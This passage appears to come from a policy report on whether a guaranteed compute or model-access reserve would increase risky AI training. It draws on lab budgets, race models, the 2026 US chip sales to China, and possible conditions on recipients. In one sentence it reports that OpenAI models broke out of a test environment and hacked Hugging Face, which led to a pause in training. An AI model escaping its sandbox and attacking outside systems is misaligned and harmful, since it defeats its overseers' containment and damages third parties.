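| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | Research compute $141 million | Final training runs 22.6% of research compute |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Research compute $216 million | Final training runs 12.3% of research compute |

The shares for final training runs are uncertain. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, one of which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computation because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

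The OpenAI estimate is also old. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in early 2026 that foundational research still took most of the company's compute, according to The American Bazaar, which cited the Financial Times.

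A newer use of compute is running AI agents that write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs for a developer's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use in mid-August was worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay. By October the median was $2,400 and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

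These are list prices, and the compute costs OpenAI less. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are similar, 1,000 researchers who all matched the heaviest users would use about $1.3 billion of compute a year, less than 3% of the 2026 budget. That share could grow quickly. At the rate described in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, $1.3 billion would become about $40 billion in five months. Growth that fast cannot last, but agents could use a lot of freed compute before it stops.

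### Where Anthropic's extra compute went

A developer's use of additional compute is a better guide to where freed compute would go than its average budget. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose by $6.62 billion. Serving paying customers took $1.36 billion of the increase, about a fifth. Training, research and internal use took roughly 70% to 80%, depending on how much went to free users.

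Anthropic did this while it had more demand than it could serve, and while each dollar it spent on serving brought in almost $7 of revenue. The company evidently doesn't limit research to the compute left over from customers. One reason may be its plan to have AI carry out AI research, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies as the core of the business. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this plan.

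In the earlier worked example, the reserve gave the lab 30 more units of usable compute, the 20 it drew and the 10 it no longer held as a buffer. If the lab divided them as Anthropic divided its growth, 21 to 24 units would go into research. If the lab's proportions instead matched OpenAI's in 2024, about 2 units would go into final training runs, which is the relevant figure if the supplier counted only those runs as risky.

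The answer therefore varies about tenfold depending on what counts as risky training. Counting only final training runs seems too narrow, because developers learn how to make models more capable through experiments, but counting all research is too broad, because some of it is harmless or improves safety. Anthropic bought much of this compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending reflects a long-term plan. A developer might use an unexpected gain in compute differently.

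### What OpenAI did when it restricted a model

OpenAI's September report contains the most direct evidence of what happens to compute that a developer can no longer use as planned. On 7 August 2026, the company found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level under its safety rules. It then restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments.

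In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra had accounted for about a quarter of these chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told colleagues that they were finding other work for compute they could no longer use for Astra.

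A lab this flexible would be unlikely to leave freed chips idle. But the data cover only one week at one company, and the compute moved from one kind of research to another, not from customers to research. The episode is also mildly reassuring because the compute stayed in training but moved away from the model that worried OpenAI most. Freed compute can likewise increase a lab's training without increasing its most dangerous training by the same amount.

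### What makes compute hard to move

Whether a lab can use freed chips for training depends partly on their type. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Software for one type usually needs adapting before it runs well on another, so a lab that frees TPUs gains little for a training run it has written for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic manages all its chips as one pool, which suggests that it has done much of this adapting. OpenAI says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents have different requirements for chips, networks, power and response times.

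The connections between chips can matter as much as the chips, because one slow link can hold up all the other links in a large conventional training run. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which draws on Bloomberg, attributes SpaceX's decision to lease out the site to communication delays, an ageing network and the site's mixture of chips.

The lease has other explanations. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Musk wrote that his company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. An analyst quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) said that Grok, Musk's chatbot, never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1. All three accounts could be true, and together they suggest that a developer may rent out older chips even when it wants newer ones for training.

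Contracts affect whether a developer uses freed chips or gives them up. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion over the life of the contracts, however much it uses. It can end its five-year leases for TPUs from the chip designer Broadcom only if there is a default. SpaceX's chips, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of them arrive, are much easier to give up. A reserve would therefore be more likely to increase training at a lab with long, fixed contracts than at one that rents by the month.

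Electricity is a serious obstacle to building new data centres but a much smaller one to using freed chips, which already have power and cooling. The cost of power also gives developers little reason to switch those chips off. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the building cost evenly over five years, operating costs are only about 11% of the annual total, so even if they were all electricity, an idle data centre would cost almost as much as a busy one.

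### Why reinforcement learning can use serving chips

A developer can run reinforcement learning on chips that are poorly suited to conventional training. In this kind of training, copies of the model repeatedly attempt a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a test or another model scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, sends the new weights to the copies and repeats the process. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers, and the copies do not need fast connections to one another.

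Suppose producing attempts takes four-fifths of the compute in a run. A lab with 10 units of closely connected chips uses 8 to produce attempts and 2 to adjust the weights. A reserve then frees 30 units of serving chips at scattered sites. The lab can now produce attempts on 32 units (the 30 freed and 2 of the original ones) and adjust the weights on the other 8. The run is four times as large, although none of the freed chips has joined the closely connected cluster.

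In practice the gain would be smaller. Sending new weights to distant sites takes time, and the model learns less from attempts made by an out-of-date copy. The lab also needs enough tasks it can score reliably.

Even so, small serving sites are more useful for frontier training than their size and location suggest. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, attribute major recent gains in AI capabilities to increased compute for reinforcement learning. Hardware is also improving faster at inference than in raw computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A supplier therefore cannot assume that chips a lab bought for serving will stay out of training.

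### Training more, serving more or buying less

A developer could also respond to a reserve by renting fewer chips. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If a reserve freed some of Anthropic's other chips, the obvious way to save money would be to end the most expensive rentals.

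How much extra compute a developer would gain from a reserve depends on whether it can rent as much as it wants. If it can, it has already rented all the compute it considers worth the price, for training as well as for customers. Suppose such a developer rents 20 units on short-term contracts and a reserve frees 22 units of its own. It would end all its rentals and gain only 2 units. But if short-term compute is too scarce for the developer to rent all it wants, it would keep its rentals and gain all 22.

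Conditions in 2026 have been closer to scarcity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of AI output was growing by a factor of three to four a year and demand by a factor of about ten, though it called the comparison difficult. Anthropic expects to rent more short-term compute in the near future, but a company that can find $5 billion of it in one quarter does not face an absolute shortage. Some freed compute would probably replace rentals.

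A lack of money does not seem to be holding back the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A reserve that only saved such a company money would probably have little effect on training.

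Compute limits research, but other constraints can matter more for a time. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). More chips would not have let those large runs start sooner.

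Sam Altman expects confidence in safety to "increasingly set the pace of AI progress", according to a forum thread, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. If he is right, more of the freed compute would go to smaller runs, experiments and serving customers. But in its September report, OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI agents remove other bottlenecks. A reserve could then add more to training in a few years than it would today, unless safety rules hold developers back first.

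### Model access instead of compute

A supplier can offer access to its model instead of chips. If a lab sends some of its customers' requests to that model, it frees the chips that would have handled them. The amount of compute freed depends on how much the lab would have used for those requests, not how much the supplier uses. If the supplier uses 10 units on requests that would have taken the lab 15, the lab frees 15 units but the supplier records only 10. Many customers want a particular model and would not accept a substitute for long, which limits how many requests a lab could redirect.

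The supplied model can also replace a lab's own coding agents, and it can speed up research if it is better than the lab's models. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the increase may be because researchers gave them different tasks. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest model to working with a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer.

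Faster research has the same effect as extra compute, but it would not show up in a count of chips. If better agents let a lab get 10% more from 60 units of research compute, the lab gains the equivalent of 6 units without freeing any. The size of this effect is unclear. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Faster coding also helps less when experiments are waiting for chips.

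A recipient can also train its own model on the supplied model's answers, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation lets a trailing lab skip some of the experiments that the leaders had to run. MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits with its having skipped experiments. But Z.ai did not clearly do so, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

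Suppliers may struggle to distinguish distillation from ordinary use. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic has tried to limit distillation but has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from it. A reserve of model access would face the same problem unless it limited what recipients could do with the model's answers.

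Model access may therefore free fewer chips than a compute reserve would, but it can give the recipient some of what the supplier learned in building its model. How much this helps depends on how far the recipient is behind the supplier.

### Frontier labs, smaller labs and state-backed labs

A frontier lab has large serving operations, flexible software and plenty of research that needs more chips, so it could redirect most of a reserve. The effect on its training might still be small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. A reserve that freed 30,000 H100s would have equaled about eight days of that growth. A supplier would have to offer far more to change the lab's plans. Access to another developer's model would also add little to the lab's research unless that model was clearly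 better than its own.

Google is a partial exception because its AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares chips with the rest of the company. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and advertising and other internal uses take some of the remainder. Freed chips could therefore go to advertising or to cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so the chips could also be used for another frontier lab's training runs.

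Renting 30,000 H100s for a year would cost about $390 million to $790 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. That is several times what MiniMax, a smaller lab, spends on research compute in a year. But a smaller lab has far fewer chips serving customers, and if it can use the reserved compute only for that purpose, it cannot free more chips than those.

MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, so it could put money it saved on serving into research, or keep it. A smaller company is more likely than Anthropic to be short of money, so giving it savings is more dangerous. Model access could matter even more, because the lab would get better coding agents than it could build, and answers it could train its own model on.

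A state-backed lab's compute budget is harder to see because such a lab usually has no investors to inform. The lab may have few paying customers, so it would have less serving compute to free, but it would also lack a strong reason to spend the freed compute on customers. If a reserve took over AI services for hospitals or tax offices, the government could move the freed chips to whatever it considered most urgent, including military research, or it could save the money.

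Chip supply might then matter more than the budget. A government that can buy chips freely only saves money through a reserve, and it could have paid for more training anyway. But if a government cannot buy enough advanced chips, for example because of export controls, its position is more like India's before 2008, and a reserve frees chips that it could not simply have bought.

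## Whether assured access leads recipients to train less

A reserve that frees compute can still reduce risky training if the recipient forgoes enough training of its own. In the earlier example, the lab put 11 units of freed compute into risky training, so it would have to forgo more than 11 of its original 25 units for the total to fall. Nobody has measured forgone training, because no guarantee of this kind exists yet. The evidence comes from formal models of AI races and from the dispute over US chip sales to China.

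### Why a recipient might stop racing

Dennis and colleagues argue that a country with assured access may forgo training because it loses less by coming second. A country that will share in the results of AI no matter who develops it has less reason to take risks to develop it first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) expresses the cost of coming second as a single number. If there is no disaster, the winner of the race gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. An example with invented odds shows how far W would have to fall. Suppose a country that is behind has a 30% chance of winning if it races, but its joining creates a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If it stays out, the leader wins safely. The country's expected payoffs are:

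- Staying out: 1 − W
- Racing: 0.85 × [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − W)]

If W is 0.9, racing is worth 0.31 and staying out is worth 0.10. If assured access lowers W to 0.2, racing is worth 0.73 and staying out is worth 0.80, so the country does better by staying out. The two options are worth the same when W is about 0.37. Access that lowered W only from 0.9 to 0.5 would therefore not change the country's decision, although it could still free some of its compute.

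*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* deals with countries, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses similar payoffs for companies. A company that loses the race gets less than the winner, so every company has a reason to cut corners on safety.

A smaller prize for winning removes only part of the incentive to train quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits this incentive into competition with rivals, a preference for getting AI's benefits sooner, and the fact that a developer does not bear all the harm it might cause. Assured access mainly reduces the first. A developer that had no rivals, or did not mind losing to them, could still train too fast for the other two reasons.

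### Whether the promise would last

Access lowers W only if the recipient expects to get it. Suppose W is 0.2 if the supplier keeps its promise and 0.9 if it breaks it. The country in the example would then stay out only if it were at least 76% sure the supplier would keep its promise. That is a lot of confidence to require between rival states, because no court can enforce the promise.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines when such a promise could hold without outside enforcement. In its model, two states develop AI, and one is ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce "transformative AI", which gives the state that reaches it first a lasting advantage and the other a lasting loss.

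The states can avoid a race by making a deal in which the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting as they would without a deal, which usually means racing. The laggard learns as fast as it would have through its own research, without paying for that research, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is certain to win, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is doing research.

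Whether the leader and the laggard both accept a deal depends on the gap between them. In one numerical example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". Lower stakes do not necessarily help. When Stafford and Trager reduced the cost of losing in this example, the laggard would have accepted a deal at any gap, but the leader would not have offered one.

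The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but the deal can break down. Only the leader is making discoveries, so the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race.

Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard but do not model it. It seems closer to money than to shared knowledge, because the supplier can withhold it. A country that closes its own training programme and relies on a foreign API will gradually lose the researchers and experience it would need to start again, so the more training it forgoes, the less it can do if the supplier breaks the promise. A cautious government might therefore keep a training programme going as insurance,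 which is a serious difficulty for a reserve of model access.

Guaranteed compute strengthens the recipient's position by letting it keep running and improving its own models. But this also makes it easier to redirect resources to risky training.

Under the deal in the model, the laggard also loses its supply if it does any research, a condition that a simple reserve would lack. Without this condition, a recipient could accept the access and keep training, just as users of the nuclear fuel banks may keep enriching uranium. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot detect secret research, for example when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful. In those cases the laggard has little to gain from cheating.

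### Who has training to give up

Even a trustworthy supplier may not offer what the recipient wants. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that being able to use someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train or adapt models to its own language, institutions and laws. If a government trains models mainly to serve its citizens in their own language, access to a foreign model that does this well might be enough. If it wants control over the technology, or the prestige of having built it, better access will do little to reduce its training.

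Some terms would also make recipients want independence more. Dennis and colleagues warn that a ban on developing competing models, or a requirement to use the supplier's cloud services, could stop a country from building its own abilities. The supplier might impose such a ban to ensure that the recipient forgoes training, but the recipient might refuse the reserve because of it.

Most countries have no frontier training to forgo. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large GPU clusters and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Guaranteed access could be valuable to a country with no prospect of training a frontier model, but F would be zero. The best candidates are states and companies that could afford a serious training programme but have not yet committed to one.

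For the others, a reserve might still make risky work easier to detect, even if it didn't reduce the amount. Gomes argues that when countries cannot get access through supervised channels, some of the demand moves to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models that people run on their own machines. Subsidised access to a monitored cloud would keep more of this activity where auditors can see it.

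### How help can draw a laggard into a race

Help can also have the opposite effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, models two states developing a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level each period. At any time, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. Deploying a version at the limit of the state's knowledge is more dangerous than deploying a less capable one. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is safe and certain to succeed.

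The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the "enmity" between them, meaning how much each would mind the other winning. A disaster gives both −1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

Suppose the leader has reached the second level and the laggard is still at the first. The following odds are based on a case in the paper with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3) and show what happens if the laggard deploys a basic version of the technology.

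| Result of one attempt | Laggard is behind | Laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| It wins | 25% | 45% |
| It causes a disaster | 25% | 5% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

A laggard will probably lose if it waits. An attempt gives it a 25% chance of avoiding that loss of 0.3, an expected gain of 0.075. But an attempt also brings a 25% chance of a disaster, which is 0.7 worse than losing, so the expected loss is 0.175. Because the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, the laggard doesn't make the attempt.

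Once it has caught up, it has an even chance of winning if it waits, so waiting is worth −0.15. An attempt now has a 45% chance of improving on that by 0.15, worth 0.068, and a 5% chance of making it worse by 0.85, which costs 0.043. It deploys, and the former leader does the same. (This calculation ignores later periods, but the full model leads to the same choices.)

The overall risk can be worked out from the same figures. When the states are level, the chance that one of them causes a disaster in a given period is 7.5%. The next period starts from the same position only if both attempts come to nothing (25%) and neither state gains knowledge (56.25%). The chance that the race ends in disaster is therefore:

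0.075 ÷ (1 − 0.25 × 0.5625) = about 8.7%

Neither state deploys while the laggard is behind, so danger arises only if the laggard catches up before the leader reaches the safe level. The chance of that is 43%, which makes the overall risk 43% of 8.7%, or about 3.7%. Help that closed the gap at once would more than double the overall risk.

The result can reverse if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows. The laggard may then deploy while still behind, because it considers losing almost as bad as a disaster. If help lets it catch up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the shared risk. The effect of help therefore depends on how hostile and how capable the recipient is, and a supplier could easily misjudge both.

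The model concerns when states deploy a technology, not how much they train. It also fixes the speed of research and includes no penalty for effort, so it cannot be used to estimate how much compute a laggard would add. A reserve narrows the gap only if it improves the recipient's own models. Serving hospitals from the supplier's machines does not directly improve those models, but the recipient could improve them by training on the chips this frees or on the supplied model's answers.

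When help arrives may matter too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the companies are level with each other, both pause if their AI is not too far ahead of safety research, and both race if it is further ahead. The model does not include a reserve, but by its logic, extra compute could do more harm if it took companies past the point where they would still pause.

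### The insurance effect

A guarantee also reduces what a lab loses if a training run fails. Suppose a lab is considering a huge run with a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of losing 80, because it would have to neglect its customers to free the chips. The expected result is 40 − 48 = −8, so the lab doesn't start. If a reserve would halve the loss by keeping the customers served, the expected result becomes 40 − 24 = 16, and the lab goes ahead. The guarantee can have this effect even if the run succeeds and the lab never draws on the reserve.

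Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. In their model, risk compensation can leave the overall risk higher despite the safety improvement. A reserve doesn't provide even that initial improvement, because it doesn't make training runs safer.

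The same effect could weaken pressure from a lab's other suppliers. If a cloud company threatens to cut off a lab because it disapproves of the lab's training, the threat is weaker if a reserve would replace the lost capacity. Russia's fuel reserve at Angarsk avoids this problem by excluding countries whose suppliers cut them off for breaking non-proliferation rules. A compute reserve that opened after any loss of supply would support even labs that were cut off because of their own conduct.

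But a guarantee can also reduce training if the recipient was training only in case a supplier cut it off. It could have the opposite effect on a frontier lab that trains to overtake its rivals, because the lab would lose less if the training failed. A supplier would therefore need to know why a recipient trains, as well as how much.

### The dispute over chip sales to China

US chip sales to China are the closest real case of a supplier deciding whether access will make a rival more dependent or more capable. They differ from a reserve because the buyers pay for the chips, nobody guarantees future supply, and no failure elsewhere triggers a delivery. The case can therefore show how a capable country treats access it does not trust and how it divides work between imported and domestic chips, but not how a recipient would respond to a promise it trusted.

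Supporters of chip sales to China say that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for the sales, arguing that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Opponents say that the chips add to China's total computing power and free domestic chips for other work, including military work. There is the same disagreement over whether assured access leads recipients to forgo training or frees their own compute for other uses.

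US policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. It agreed to allow sales again in July, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

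Financial Express reports that under a January 2026 rule, exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers, the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, and they were subject to a 25% tariff on the way. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000.

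China then kept most of the chips out. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing licensed the first deliveries in August, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

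The amount of compute the sales added therefore depends on which chips one counts. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same raw computing power, so these numbers can be compared with the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Chips | Number | Compared with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the United States by May 2026 | 879,868 | 52% |
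| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 | 35% |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | under 200,000 | under 12% |
| Received by one large Chinese company | about 10,000 | 0.6% |

Deliveries to the mainland were too small to change China's position much. If Beijing had let in everything Washington approved, the effect would have been large.

### Imported chips for training, domestic chips for customers

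Beijing's reported plan for the imports supports the opponents' view of how the chips would be used. CNA cites a report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but want them to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. Under that plan, companies would use the imported chips directly for training, the use that US opponents of the sales worry about most, without first having to free domestic chips for it.

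A supplier might respond by allowing its chips to be used only for inference, but a Chinese company could then serve its customers with the imported chips and train on Chinese ones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself. The restriction would still have some effect, because Chinese chips do not yet match the H200.

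Chinese companies have also found ways to train on hardware made for other purposes. In early tests, ByteDance and others found that large numbers of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips, which are made for desktops and comply with US export rules, could together train small models. Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of these chips, although Beijing may not allow such large purchases.

The supporters' argument works only if sales slow the growth of China's own chip industry. To cancel out 200,000 imported chips over four years, for example, the sales would have to reduce Chinese output by an average of 50,000 equally powerful chips a year. That seems unlikely while Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they make. Huawei's rotating chairman said in September that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to the Korean news report *中,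 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026). The main constraint on Chinese output is manufacturing equipment. If one company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, another can buy the Huawei chip, and China's total supply of chips rises.

Dependence could matter more over a longer period. Companies that keep using Nvidia's software have less reason to adapt their programs to Chinese chips, and Chinese chipmakers learn less from them. Once the equipment shortage eases, the loss of customers could also reduce investment. But nobody has shown that the H20 or H200 sales had this effect, and so few chips were delivered that it would be almost impossible to detect.

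### China's choice in late 2026

The policy changed again on 16 November 2026, when the United States announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to data centres abroad that provide large-scale computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later and targeted a route that many had used. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, though it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Huang was out of office at the time, but HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* reports that he has since returned, so the halt may not last.

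HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might be available to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Such an offer would do little to make a recipient forgo training, since access would come only after the chips had fallen behind.

정 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have decided to move part of next year's budget from Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese chips. This fits the case for forgone training, which implies that recipients invest more in alternatives when access becomes less reliable. But it doesn't follow that reliable access would make them invest less. Beijing was already promoting domestic chips and refusing American ones while Washington was willing to sell. The budgets also concern where the companies get their compute, not how much they train with it.

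The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a Georgetown University researcher who said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia's halt. Distrust of the supplier and a wish for independence could both explain the refusal, and a firm guarantee would address only the distrust. Chinese companies, by contrast, wanted far more chips than either government would allow, and the price of an H200 server on the unofficial market roughly tripled in a year. A guarantee might therefore appeal to a company without changing its country's plans, because the government decides whether the company may rely on it.

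## Conditions on a recipient's own compute, and how to check them

Stafford and Trager modelled a deal between rival states in which the state that was behind lost its supply if it did any research of its own. A reserve could include a similar term. This would be a whole-developer condition, which binds the recipient's own compute as well as what it receives. A supply-only condition binds only the compute or access supplied, much as an inspector might check one reactor but not the rest of a country's nuclear material.

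### What a supply-only condition can catch

The lab in the earlier example had 100 units of compute, drew 20 more to serve customers and raised its risky training from 25 units to 36 without breaking the supplier's rule. Stricter enforcement of that rule would not have prevented the increase, because the lab ran all the extra training on its own chips.

A supply-only condition is more useful when the recipient has no close substitute for what is supplied. If the supplier's chips are much better for training than the recipient's own, a ban on training with them keeps the best hardware out of the recipient's largest runs. A ban on using a supplied model's answers as training data can help for the same reason, because a lab with weaker models cannot produce equally good answers itself. The supplier also receives every request to the model, so it can at least look for suspicious patterns. But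 neither ban restricts how the lab uses the chips it already has.

### Four promises about the developer's own compute

The most direct whole-developer condition is a cap on training. The lab could promise to keep its average training use in each quarter to 25 units or less, so the 11 freed units would have to go to something else. A higher average would be a breach, and the lab might have to shrink its training cluster before it could draw on the reserve again. The level of the cap is hard to choose. A lab that would have doubled its training anyway gives up far more under this cap than the reserve added, while a cap high enough to allow the doubling may also leave room for training on the freed chips.

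A cap can instead apply to each training run. Scholars usually measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt the offending project.

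These limits are low for a large lab. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a run achieves 40% of that, the 30,000 chips freed in the first example of this kind could perform in one day:

30,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = about 10²⁴ FLOP

The lab's chips would reach the coalition's ban threshold in a day, but would need a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Under a per-run cap at that level, the lab could still use the same chips for many smaller runs and experiments, which already account for most of the research compute at the developers for which estimates exist.

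A supplier might care more about how a lab trains than how much, and require safeguards for every large run, whichever chips the lab uses. Under the rules Belfield outlines, a company would notify the government before a frontier run and might later have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. It would also have to protect the model's weights from theft and let independent testers examine the model. Regulators would treat an unannounced run as a breach and halt it, and could penalise the lab and the data centre, depending on who was to blame.

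This condition fits the objection best, because training with adequate safeguards is not risky, however much of it a lab does. It is also the hardest to write clearly, because deciding whether a safety case is good enough takes more judgement than checking whether a lab announced a run. A supplier looking for an excuse to withdraw could always find a fault in the safety case.

Standards from the industry itself might leave less to argue about. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, although he says some of this coordination would need government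 support to be legal. If they reached such an agreement, a reserve could adopt it, and the supplier would not have to write the rules.

The lab could also promise to keep spending its own compute on the covered use. Aid donors have long asked governments for something similar. In the example, the lab would keep 60 of its own units on customers however much it drew from the reserve. If there were enough extra customers, all 20 units from the reserve would then have to serve them, and additionality would rise from 0.4 to 1. The lab could still cut its buffer by 10 units and put 5 of them into risky training, bringing that training to 30 units instead of 36.

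The lab would break this promise if it used an average of less than 60 units of its own compute to serve customers over a quarter. If it averaged 48, the supplier could charge the market price for 12 of the 20 units it drew from the reserve. The lab would then have bought the compute that replaced its own, so the reserve would have freed much less of the lab's resources.

A fixed floor stops working as the lab grows. Suppose the lab would have used 90 units of its own compute on customers next year without the reserve. It could draw 20 units from the reserve, cut its own customer compute to 78 and still be well above a floor of 60 units. A floor set at 60% of the lab's compute would rise as the lab grew, but it would penalise a lab that served the same customers with fewer chips.

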